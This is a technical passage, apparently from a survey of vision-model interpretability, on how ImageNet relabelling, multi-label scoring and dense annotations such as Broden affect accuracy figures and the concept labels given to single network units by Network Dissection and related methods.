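A model that never trained on ImageNet's labels had little chance to learn these habits, so better labels should raise its score more. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* tests this on the 625 relabelled classes, using a metric similar to ReaL accuracy that also treats synonyms as the same class. The last column below covers 1,894 images where the annotators found exactly one valid label, which differed from the original.

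| Model | Original labels | New labels | Images with a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (multimodal) | 37.1% | 47.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal) | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (images with text) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| EVA-02 (supervised on ImageNet) | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |

The five multimodal models gained 6.0 to 10.8 points, while the three supervised ones changed by −0.1 to +1.3. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. As on ReImageNet, EVA-02 lost about as many correct answers as it gained. It was right under both sets of labels on only 84.4% of images, so nearly 6% of its answers went from right to wrong.

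The team counted any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images that contain no ImageNet object, which raises all the new scores. Without those images, GPT-4o scores 81.6% and EVA-02 89.6%, so the gap is 8.0 points instead of 7.7. The rule therefore isn't the main reason the gap narrowed. Multimodal models also gained 5 to 6 points on ReImageNet, where the team excluded such images.

How researchers turn a language model's answer into a class name can affect the model's score more than the labels do. Even when given all 1,000 class names, LLaVA-OneVision answered with a name that wasn't on the list 26.8% of the time. On the new labels, it scores 52.8% if those answers count as wrong, 62.8% if each of them is matched to the class name with the most similar text representation, and 70.6% if the model describes the image freely before matching. This 18-point range is about twice what LLaVA-OneVision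 gained from the relabelling.

Some good answers probably still count as wrong under the new labels. Annotators rechecked images where the original label was wrong and GPT-4o disagreed with the new one. They saw several suggested labels without knowing their sources, and in about half the cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

### The accuracy drop on ImageNetV2

Multi-label scoring may also explain part of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 images from 2019. Models trained on ImageNet did 11 to 14 points worse on it, although its creators had followed the original procedure. They suggested that the new images were slightly harder. Another team later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the creators had selected images, which left 3.6 points unexplained.

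Anzaku and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that more of the new images have several valid labels. They put the share at about 48% in ImageNetV2, using labels from their own earlier work, and 16% in the original validation set, using ReaL. They then tested 315 models on both sets:

| Score | Drop from the original set to ImageNetV2 | Models with a drop below 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | About 6–14 points | None |
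| ReaL accuracy | 0–11 points | 78 |
| ASMA | 0–6 points | 4 |

Average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA) scores variable top-k predictions. It groups images by their number of valid labels, computes an accuracy for each group and averages the results. Each group counts equally, so the 161 original validation images with five labels have as much weight as the 39,394 with one.

The printed formula for this accuracy can't be the one they used. For an image with annotations y and predictions ŷ, both lists of zeros and ones over C classes, it is

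accuracy = (number of classes c where y_c = ŷ_c) / C

With C = 1,000, nearly every class is a zero in both lists. A model that named three wrong classes for the collie photograph would disagree with the annotation on six classes, the three it named and the three it missed, and score 99.4%. A model that named nine wrong classes for an image with nine labels would still score 98.2%. On a test set described below, where images have two, three, four, six or nine labels, no model could average less than 99.0%, so a 6-point drop would be impossible, yet the best reported score is 74.5%.

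The team probably left out the classes that are zero in both lists. They describe ASMA as extending a standard multi-label accuracy, which usually means the IoU of the predicted and valid labels. Under that measure, a model with two of the collie photograph's three labels among its top three would score 2/4 = 0.50. The share of valid labels found, here 2/3, would also fit the reported range. Until it is clear which measure they used, the change from 0–11 points to 0–6 is hard to interpret, because a point of ASMA is not equivalent to a point of ReaL accuracy.

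A bigger problem is that the labels for the two test sets come from different procedures. ReaL's 16% is too low because raters never saw half of the images. Anzaku and colleagues report that when Shankar and colleagues had the same people label samples from both sets, the shares with several labels were 30.0% and 34.4%, a difference of 4 points instead of 32. An image with more labels is easier to get right under ReaL accuracy, so some of the narrowing may come from a procedure that gave ImageNetV2 images more labels.

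Anzaku and colleagues compared images with the same number of labels, which removes the effect of one test set having more multi-label images. Even if we take the labels at face value, the median model still found fewer of the valid labels on ImageNetV2 in most of these groups. Their conclusion that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 on average goes further than these results support. The number of labels explains some of the drop, but probably less than the headline figures suggest.

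### PatchML: objects without their usual company

Objects in photographs tend to appear in familiar combinations, so a model could predict "keyboard" from a monitor alone. To prevent this, Anzaku and colleagues built PatchML. They cut objects out of the ImageNet validation images along existing bounding boxes and placed two, three, four, six or nine of them, chosen at random, on a black square 512 pixels wide. They made five versions of the test set with different random choices, each with about 26,800 two-object images and 5,700 nine-object images.

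Models generally found a smaller share of the labels in PatchML images than in ordinary photographs, and the ranking changed a lot. None of the seven models with the highest top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was among the ten best on PatchML. One version of the VOLO network rose from 69th to 6th, and CaiT-M48 from 81st to 10th.

These jumps look larger than they are because the leading models have such similar ImageNet scores, with only about 2.5 points of top-1 accuracy between 8th place and 81st. Input size may also matter, since eight of the ten best models on PatchML take images larger than the common 224 by 224 pixels. At 224 pixels, each object in a nine-object image is at most 56 pixels wide, and a larger input keeps more of its detail.

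Anzaku and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that all ten models were trained with richer signals than one label per image. VOLO, for example, learned from labels that another network supplied for individual patches. This is plausible, but they compared finished models that differ in many ways and did not vary the training signal alone.

### Training on several labels per image

Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026) varied the labels in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*. Relabelling ImageNet's 1.28 million training images by hand would cost too much, so they automated it in three steps.

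The first step finds regions that are likely to be objects, without using any labels. A self-supervised vision transformer computes a vector f_i for each patch i, and the similarity of two patches is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

W_ij = f_i·f_j / (‖f_i‖ ‖f_j‖)

A method called MaskCut then splits the patches into two groups so that similarity is high within each group and low between them. It solves (D − W)x = λDx, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each patch's total similarity to all the others. The solution with the second-smallest λ gives one number per patch, and the patches above the average form one group. MaskCut uses simple rules to choose which group is the object; for instance, the object should not cover most of the image's corners. It then sets that object's patches aside and repeats the split to find the next object, up to three or four times. Chen, Harun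 and Kanan pooled the regions from four different settings because no single setting worked for every image.

Next, they trained a small two-layer classifier to name regions from the average of each region's DINOv3 patch vectors, keeping DINOv3's weights fixed. To choose the training regions, they used an existing set of rough class scores for each part of each image and kept only regions that matched the image's original label with a confidence above 0.75. Giving every region that label would train the classifier to label a patch of grass "border collie".

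In the last step, the classifier scored every region, including those it had not trained on. Each class in the image's new label gets the highest score from any region, except the original class, which gets a score of 1. If one region scores 0.85 for "cat" and another 0.72 for "dog", both values go into the label. In 20.5% of the training images, at least two classes score above 0.5.

They then trained five networks on the new labels and compared them with versions trained on the original ones. They also trained each network further on COCO (80 classes) and VOC (20 classes), two collections of photographs in which annotators had marked every class present. The score on both collections is mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, one ranks the images by the model's score for a class, takes the precision at each image that contains the class, and averages these values within each class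 and then across classes.

| Network | Top-1, original labels | ReaL accuracy | COCO mAP | VOC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 → 78.7 | 84.1 → 85.6 | 77.0 → 78.9 | 89.2 → 90.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.3 → 80.2 | 84.7 → 86.7 | 79.5 → 80.2 | 90.4 → 92.2 |
| ViT-small | 81.4 → 82.0 | 87.0 → 88.1 | 79.1 → 83.3 | 91.0 → 93.3 |
| ViT-base | 83.7 → 83.4 | 88.2 → 88.8 | 83.0 → 84.7 | 92.7 → 94.5 |
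| ViT-large | 84.6 → 84.3 | 88.6 → 89.3 | 84.8 → 86.4 | 93.4 → 95.0 |

The new training appeared to do slight harm to the two largest vision transformers (ViTs) when they were scored only on the original labels. The team also broke down the ReaL results for ResNet-50 by number of labels per image. Compared with training on the original labels, the new training raised mAP by 0.7 points on images with one label and by 3.2 to 3.6 points on images with more, where one would expect the new labels to help.

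The extra labels may not account for the whole gain. They come from DINOv3's features and another network's class scores, so the networks also learned indirectly from stronger models. An earlier scheme gives an idea of how much this matters. It used the same rough class scores but gave each crop of an image a single set of scores adding up to 1. With that scheme, ResNet-50 reached a ReaL accuracy of 85.0%, more than half of the way from 84.1% to 85.6%.

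### An audit of ReaL

Chen, Harun and Kanan also ran their method on the validation set and compared the resulting labels with ReaL's. They sorted the images into five groups by how the two sets of labels overlapped and drew 50 images from each group. One PhD student familiar with ImageNet's classes reviewed all 250, looking up the difficult ones.

ReaL has no label for 6.3% of the validation images. The student found an ImageNet object in 64% of those sampled, and the automatic method had correctly named at least one in 94% of those. Weighting the groups by size, the team estimates that another 12.3% of the validation set is missing a valid label in ReaL but has no wrong ones. A further 3.1% has both a missing label and a wrong one. When the automatic labels included every ReaL label plus an extra one, the extra label was wrong 26% of the time, often because the object had no ImageNet class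 and the classifier chose the nearest one, such as "teddy bear" for other stuffed toys.

With 50 images per group, a figure like 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and only one person reviewed the images. The audit also appears to have counted ReaL as correct whenever the two sets of labels matched, so it would miss any object absent from both. Still, the estimate fits the other evidence. ReaL gives several labels to 15% of the validation set, and counting every image with a missing label as well would raise that share to about 30%, close to the third that ReImageNet's annotators found.

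### From a classifier's answers to its representation

All these accuracies measure a classifier's output. The last step of a typical ImageNet classifier gives each class c a score w_c·f(x) + b_c, the same linear form as a probe. When the collie photograph has only the label "border collie", training lowers the score of "seashore" along with the other 998 classes, so the classifier may rank "seashore" low even if f(x) clearly separates beaches from fields. A forward probe for "seashore" would learn its own weights from correctly labeled images and might detect the beach easily.

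A label that appears in the top k must be readable from f(x) by a linear rule, but a label's absence is only weak evidence that the representation doesn't encode it. For some PatchML images with nine objects, the best model's nine highest-scoring classes were exactly the objects present, so its final representation encoded all nine.

The gains on COCO and VOC are also indirect evidence, because the networks trained for another 100 passes on those photographs. The gains show that the new labels gave the networks a better starting point, but the further training could have changed what the representations encode. Chen, Harun and Kanan made one direct measurement of the representations, an entropy score based on each image's distance to its nearest neighbours. The score is higher when the representations are more spread out. For ViT-base on ImageNet images, it rose from 562 with the original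 labels to 791 with the new ones. This suggests less of the class collapse described earlier, but it doesn't show which concepts account for the extra spread.

The region classifier comes closer to testing for a concept, because DINOv3 was never trained on ImageNet's labels and its weights stayed fixed. A small network could often use a region's average vector to identify a second object that ReaL had missed. But the network had two layers, so this doesn't show that a linear probe would do as well. MaskCut had also already separated the object from the rest of the image.

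## Matching single units to densely labelled concepts

To test whether a single unit responds to sand, we need images in which someone has marked the sand. Bau and colleagues built such a dataset, Broden, for Network Dissection, their method for giving each unit a name and a score.

### What Broden contains

Broden is short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". It combines over 60,000 images from five older collections and covers six kinds of concept:

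| Kind | Where the labels come from | Number of concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Pascal-Context and ADE | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Part | Pascal-Part and ADE | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | A program | 11 | 59,250 |

Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. In the collie photograph, every pixel would count as "beach", including those of the red ball. A program labelled each pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

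The rows add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives a total of 1,197. The totals probably differ because some words appear in more than one row, for instance when one collection labels something as an object and another labels it as a part.

The same thing can have different names in the five collections, so the team merged labels that shared a synonym and dropped words for position such as "left" and "top". They ignored 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and kept only labels with at least 10 images.

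In Broden, one pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" gets the labels "cat" and "leg", and also "black" if the cat is black. A unit that is active there could be responding to cats, legs or black things, and only its activity on other images can show which.

### The scoring procedure

Bau and colleagues designed the method for convolutional networks, the standard type of image network before vision transformers. In a convolutional layer, each unit computes the same weighted sum at every position in the image. Its output is a coarse grid of activations called an activation map, which measures 14 by 14 in the last such layer of VGG16, a network from 2014. Network Dissection treats the map as a rough attempt to outline a concept:

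1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the activation map of each unit k.
2. Set a threshold T_k for each unit so that its activation exceeds T_k at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations, filling in values between grid points by interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach T_k. Call this set of pixels M_k(x).
4. For each concept c, compare M_k(x) with L_c(x), the pixels annotated with c, and compute one IoU for the whole dataset.
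5. Count the unit as a detector of c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest IoU.
6. Count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector. Ten dog units add only one to this total.

The score in the fourth step is

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums leave out any image that has no labels of the same kind as c. Suppose a unit detects cats, and a photograph from OpenSurfaces shows a cat on a sofa. OpenSurfaces labels materials but not objects, so no pixels in the photograph are labelled as cat. If the sums included this photograph, the unit's correct response would enlarge the union but not the intersection, which would lower the score. For "cat", the method therefore uses only images with at least one object label, though annotators may not have looked for cats in all of them.

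### What the two thresholds allow

The 0.5% and 0.04 thresholds interact in a way that rules out some concepts. Let u be the share of pixels that a unit marks and p the share annotated with a concept. The intersection can't be larger than u and the union can't be smaller than p, so

IoU ≤ u / p

If a unit is active on a fraction u = 0.005 of the pixels, its IoU with a concept that covers a fraction p can reach 0.04 only if p ≤ 0.005 / 0.04 = 0.125. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels therefore can't have a detector. If sky covered 20%, a unit active only on sky would score at most 0.025, and the method would not count it as a detector.

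Below this limit, the cut-off is much stricter for large concepts than for small ones. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, the same share as the unit marks, the unit passes when about 8% of its marked area falls on the concept. Two unrelated sets of this size would have an IoU of about 0.0025, so the cut-off is still 16 times chance. The eleven colours divide up all the pixels, so the average colour covers 9.1%. To detect a colour of that size, a unit needs about 74% of its marked area to be that colour.

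The 12.5% limit is approximate for most concepts, because a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels across the whole dataset, while the IoU covers only some of the images. If the unit marks 1% of the pixels in those images, the limit doubles to 25%. For colours, the IoU covers all the images, so the limit should hold almost exactly.

Zhou and colleagues tried marking from 0.25% to 4% of positions. With larger shares, the method matched more units to general concepts such as colours and textures. Two units that the usual setting matched to paintings and horses both became detectors of brown. This may be partly because the inequality's limit on p rises to 100% at 4%, so even the most widespread concepts can pass. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5% to bring out the specific concepts. A label such as "horse" therefore describes the unit's strongest responses, and at moderate activations the same unit may respond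 to brown things in general.

### Does it matter which directions the units are?

An earlier study found that random weighted sums of units looked as meaningful as single units. If so, we would learn little about a unit from its label, because almost any direction in the representation would have an equally good one. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, after training the network to recognise 205 types of scene. They drew a random rotation Q, replaced the representation f(x) with Qf(x), and scored the new coordinates as if they were units. As noted earlier, the number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations in the same direction reduced it less.

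The rotation destroys no information, so a network that first undoes it gives exactly the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn directly from the rotated activations. They retrained the last three layers of a scene classifier and got 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and the number of concepts matched to single units fell in both.

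These results show that training aligned units with nameable concepts far better than chance would. They don't show that the units are the best directions for those concepts, or that this alignment is necessary for the network to work. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly concludes from its own rotation tests that the choice of directions matters, but that a network can reach the same accuracy with more than one choice.

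One plausible reason units are special is that a convolutional network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. In a linear network, the next layer could undo any rotation of the representation, so nothing would distinguish the units from other directions.

The earlier study may have reached a different conclusion because it judged a direction's meaning by the image patches that activated it most, and a handful of top images can make a direction look more selective than it is. For example, Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction whose top patches consistently contain heads, although its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit.

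### Checking the labels against people's

Bau and colleagues also tested whether people agreed with the labels. In an earlier project, people had written short descriptions of AlexNet's units after looking at the patches that activated each one most. The team first asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each description was valid, and kept only the units that passed. Workers then saw 15 images per unit, with the active regions highlighted, and either the human description or the Network Dissection label. They voted on whether the phrase fitted most of the patches, without knowing where it came from.

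| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human descriptions judged to fit | Network Dissection labels judged to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, the automatic labels are good but clearly worse than human ones. The 71% excludes the 62 units without a valid human description, so the method found a fitting label for only a little over half of the layer's 256 units. How often the automatic labels fitted also varied widely by kind of concept. For conv5 units with object labels, 75% of the automatic labels fitted, compared with 90% of the human ones. For texture units, the figures were 39% and 96%.

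The figure at conv1 is low mainly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. People could describe most of these units in words that other people accepted. For example, people described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but Broden has no such label, and the method called the unit "crosswalk". A low IoU can therefore mean either that a unit has no clear meaning or that the vocabulary has no label for it.

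Workers saw only the patches that activated a unit most strongly, so the test also can't show how well a label describes the unit's weaker activations.

### What the counts suggested about training

The first layers of AlexNet mostly detected colours and textures, while detectors of objects and parts appeared mostly in the later layers. Deeper networks had detectors for more concepts; ResNet had the most and AlexNet the fewest. Networks trained on scenes detected more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene such as a kitchen involves recognising several objects.

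Accuracy was a poor predictor of how many concepts had a detector. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but significantly reduced the number of concepts with a detector. Tripling the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy by about half a point but produced detectors for many more concepts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may therefore favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG ranked first instead of ResNet.

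Self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to greyscale images had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues concluded that self-supervision was much weaker than labels at producing interpretable concepts. However, their method detects a concept only if a single unit matches it, and these networks may have spread each concept over several units.

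### Combining units to match one concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested how much this restriction matters. They point out that a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts to represent, so at least some concepts must involve several units. For each concept, they learned a weight w_k for every unit in a layer and predicted the concept wherever

Σ_k w_k · 1[a_k > T_k] > 0

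Here a_k is the activation of unit k at that position, T_k is its 0.5% threshold as before, and 1[…] is one if the activation is above the threshold and zero otherwise. Setting all the weights but one to zero gives the single-unit method. They trained the weights and chose the best single unit for each concept on one part of Broden, then tested both on another. This test covered the 682 concepts with pixel labels. In a second test, which also included scenes and textures, the task was only to tell whether the concept was somewhere in the image.

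In AlexNet's conv5, the combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts when outlining them and for 88.1% when detecting their presence. It usually did worse on concepts with few training images, where it overfitted, and on very small objects. Even on colours, which are simple concepts, combinations scored up to four times as high as single units.

The number of units needed varied with the task and the kind of concept. For detecting whether a concept was present, performance stopped improving by 50 of the 256 units for most kinds of concept, and by about 15 for scenes. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Individual units also contributed to several concepts. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a concept that Broden does not label.

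Combining units improved outlining by a factor of 5 to 6 in self-supervised networks, compared with 2 to 4 in supervised ones. This supports the other reading of Bau and colleagues' result, that at least part of the shortage of object detectors in self-supervised networks came from looking at one unit at a time.

For the outlining scores, Fong and Vedaldi trained and tested each combination only on images that contain the concept. A "dog" combination that outlines dogs well might also respond to sheep in images without dogs, and its IoU would not reflect this. Network Dissection's scores do count such errors, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The presence test avoids the problem by using equal numbers of images with and without the concept.

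A learned combination is a forward probe applied at each position, so its success shows that a concept is decodable. The weights also give some information about how the layer encodes the concept. Fong and Vedaldi found that concepts with similar weights tend to be related. For example, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" and "horse". Adding the weights for "grass" and "blue" and subtracting those for "green" gave a vector whose nearest concept was "sky", although the similarity was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is identical.

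### Describing one unit with a formula

A unit might also match several concepts at once. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's thresholds and IoU but allowed labels to be logical formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one unit in a scene classifier matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search. The search starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best new formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

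For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised this to 0.12, and one of ten concepts to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places but excludes football fields, so the unit seems to detect sports grounds in general.

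Some increase is inevitable, because the search can always keep a shorter formula if the longer ones are worse. A higher IoU also doesn't show that the concepts in a formula belong together. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas made of related words. Another 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated but whose concepts shared a visual theme, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for a unit that detects vertical rails. The remaining 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, like the water unit above.

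The rails unit shows that a list of unrelated words is weak evidence that a unit is polysemantic, because the list may instead reflect a gap in Broden. Even the best formulas leave most of the activity unexplained. At the average IoU of 0.099, only about 10% of the pixels that belong to either the unit or the formula belong to both.

The classifier was also more accurate on images where a unit with a high IoU was active, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.31).

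### Better searches and automatic annotation

Later work has changed each part of this procedure. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the IoU for any chosen range of activations instead of only the top 0.5%, so a unit can have one formula for its strongest responses and others for weaker ones.

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a concept that scored poorly at an early step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, present an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. It calculates the highest and lowest IoU that extensions of each partial formula could reach, and discards a partial formula if its highest value is below the lowest value guaranteed by another. On Broden this took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly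 the same as ordinary beam search.

Beam search returned a suboptimal formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The optimal formulas raised IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 on average for the ResNet units where the results differed, but they could change the interpretation of a unit. For one unit, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data don't support that reading. The optimal formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", excludes dining rooms only for flowers.

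The need for hand-drawn masks is a bigger practical limit. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced them with masks from a segmentation model that outlines any concept the user types in. For the strongest activations of a scene classifier, the average IoU was 0.079 with the automatic masks and 0.070 with human ones, but the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Others came from errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. A higher IoU with automatic masks therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is better, because the unit and the segmentation model could make the same mistakes.

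Manually adding concepts helps when the vocabulary lacks the ones a unit responds to. One unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the annotations didn't include them, and its best label was "trade name". After the researchers added the missing concepts, the search returned them and the IoU rose.

In a network trained to tell bird species apart, one unit matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 when scored on ordinary scenes with human-annotated masks. That is several times higher than most real matches in the scene classifiers, even though detecting pool tables doesn't help identify birds. IoU measures only how much the unit and the concept overlap on the chosen images, so a match may be accidental if those images differ from the ones the network was built for.

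### Do the findings hold for vision transformers?

Most of these results come from convolutional networks. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates methods for naming units, describes Network Dissection and compositional explanations as mainly applicable to convolutional units, and La Rosa and Gilpin leave transformers to future work. Adapting these methods to transformers is simple in principle, because one unit's values across all the patches form a map. For a 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches, the map is 14 by 14.

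Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, did exactly this. They wanted to know whether a unit would keep its label if the test images had been slightly different, so they repeatedly resampled the images at random and reran Network Dissection each time. They then measured how often each unit received its most common label:

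| Network | Type | Average frequency of the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Vision transformer | 91.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 79.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional, newer design | 27.8% |

The labels were most stable for the transformer and least stable for ConvNeXt, with ResNet-50 much closer to the transformer than to ConvNeXt, the other convolutional network. Stable labels aren't necessarily accurate, since a unit could receive the same poor label every time. But the ConvNeXt result suggests that a single run of the method may not describe a network reliably.

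The progression from colours to objects also seems to occur in vision transformers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in all 12 layers of four of these models, of which one was supervised, two were self-supervised and one was trained on images with text. Colours were the largest group in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. A ResNet-50 showed much the same order. The transformers could have differed, because they can combine information from the whole image in their first layer, while an early convolutional unit receives input from only a small area.

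Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect instead of pixel masks and IoU. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations with how well each of 20,000 words fits each image, according to the image-text model CLIP. They kept only units that scored above their layer's average, which left 310 to 330 of the 768 units in a typical layer. Their results can therefore show which concepts appear where, but not whether transformers have more or fewer interpretable units than convolutional networks.

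Neither team repeated the rotation experiment, and there is some reason to expect a different result. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the 768 numbers that each transformer block outputs. The next block rescales these numbers and takes weighted sums of them. Unlike AlexNet, it doesn't first apply a nonlinear function to each number, which removes one likely reason for concepts to line up with single units.

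A patch's vector can also contain information about other parts of the image. In the shape-counting network described earlier, a probe could recover the total count from a patch with only one shape. A unit that responded to dogs by activating on the sand beside them would score badly on IoU, even if it activated only in images with dogs.

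## How incomplete and overlapping labels distort a concept score

Scoring how well a unit matches a concept assumes that the annotations are correct. If annotators overlook half of the sand in a set of images, a unit that detects sand gets a different score, even though the network is the same. The size of the difference depends on the measure. Missing labels barely affect some measures, but these tend to give misleading scores when concepts overlap, as "dog" and "animal" do.

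### When half the labels are missing

In the earlier example, a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, including 80 of the 200 that contain sand. Suppose annotators missed the sand in a random half of those 200 images. Then only 100 images have the label, and the unit is active on about 40 of them. Its precision falls from 0.80 to 40 / 100 = 0.40, because 40 of its correct responses now count as mistakes. F1 falls from 0.53 to 0.40, and IoU from 0.36 to 40 / 160 = 0.25. Recall stays at 0.40, since the remaining labels are a random sample of the correct ones.

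More generally, if a share m of a concept's labels is missing at random, the measured precision is 1 − m times the true one and recall is about right. Researchers who relabel a sample of images to estimate m can therefore correct the score. In the example, 0.40 / (1 − 0.5) gives back the true precision of 0.80, and the true IoU follows from

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

Labels rarely go missing at random, though. In single-label data, an image counts as containing a concept only if the concept is the labelled object, so the missing labels are mostly for things in the background or next to something more prominent. Suppose sand is the main subject in 100 of the 200 images and only those keep the label. If the unit is active on 70 of them and on 10 of the others, its IoU rises from 0.36 to 70 / 130 = 0.54. If it is instead active on 10 of the labelled images and 70 of the others,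 its IoU falls to 10 / 190 = 0.05. Single labels therefore give higher scores to units that respond to a concept mainly when it is the main subject.

Even a perfect unit scores badly on objects that usually appear together. In ReaL, 87% of the "desktop computer" images also contain a monitor. A perfect monitor detector would be active on the 50 images labelled "monitor" and on about 43 labelled "desktop computer". Its precision against the original labels would be at most about 0.54.

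If a concept isn't in the vocabulary, all its labels are missing. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. With ImageNet's own labels, the best match for one unit was "African chameleon". After the team added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the best match became "Chinese text", with an almost perfect score.

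The source of the annotations can also matter more than the earlier comparison of human and automatic masks suggested. In another of La Rosa and Gilpin's tests, which covered one range of activations, the average IoU was 0.077 with human masks and 0.269 with automatic ones. Klotz and colleagues say that their own method's matches can only be as good and as fine-grained as the annotations.

### AUC and the precision-recall curve

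Precision, recall, F1 and IoU all require a threshold above which a unit counts as active. Two other common measures cover every threshold at once. The first is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic".) To draw the curve, one lowers the threshold step by step and plots recall against the share of images without the concept on which the unit is active. The area under this curve has a simple meaning. Pick one image with the concept and one without it, both at random, and call the unit's activations on them a⁺ and a⁻. Then

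AUC = P(a⁺ > a⁻) + ½ P(a⁺ = a⁻)

A perfect unit scores 1, and one unrelated to the concept scores 0.5.

For simplicity, suppose the sand unit is either on or off. Pairing each of the 200 images with sand with each of the 9,800 without gives 1,960,000 pairs. The unit is on for only the sand image in 80 × 9,780 = 782,400 pairs. It is on for both images or off for both in 1,175,200 pairs, which each count as half and so add 587,600. The AUC is (782,400 + 587,600) / 1,960,000 = 0.699. With half of the sand labels missing, it is 0.697. The AUC changes little because the 100 unlabelled sand images make up only 1% of the images counted as having no sand.

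For the same reason, AUC can be high even when a unit matches a concept poorly. Suppose another unit is active on 500 images, including 190 of the 200 with sand. Its AUC is 0.96, but its precision is only 0.38, since 310 of the images it responds to have no sand. Those 310 are just 3% of the images without sand, so they barely lower the AUC. The unit's IoU is 0.37, almost the same as the first unit's 0.36, although the first unit's AUC is only 0.70.

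The second measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls:

area = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth threshold. This is the average precision that researchers use to score classifiers on COCO and VOC. The first unit gets 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.33. The second term comes from lowering the threshold until every image counts as active. The second unit gets 0.36. When half the labels are missing, the first unit's area falls to 0.17. An unrelated unit scores roughly the share of images that contain the concept, here 0.02, so areas for rare and common concepts are not directly comparable.

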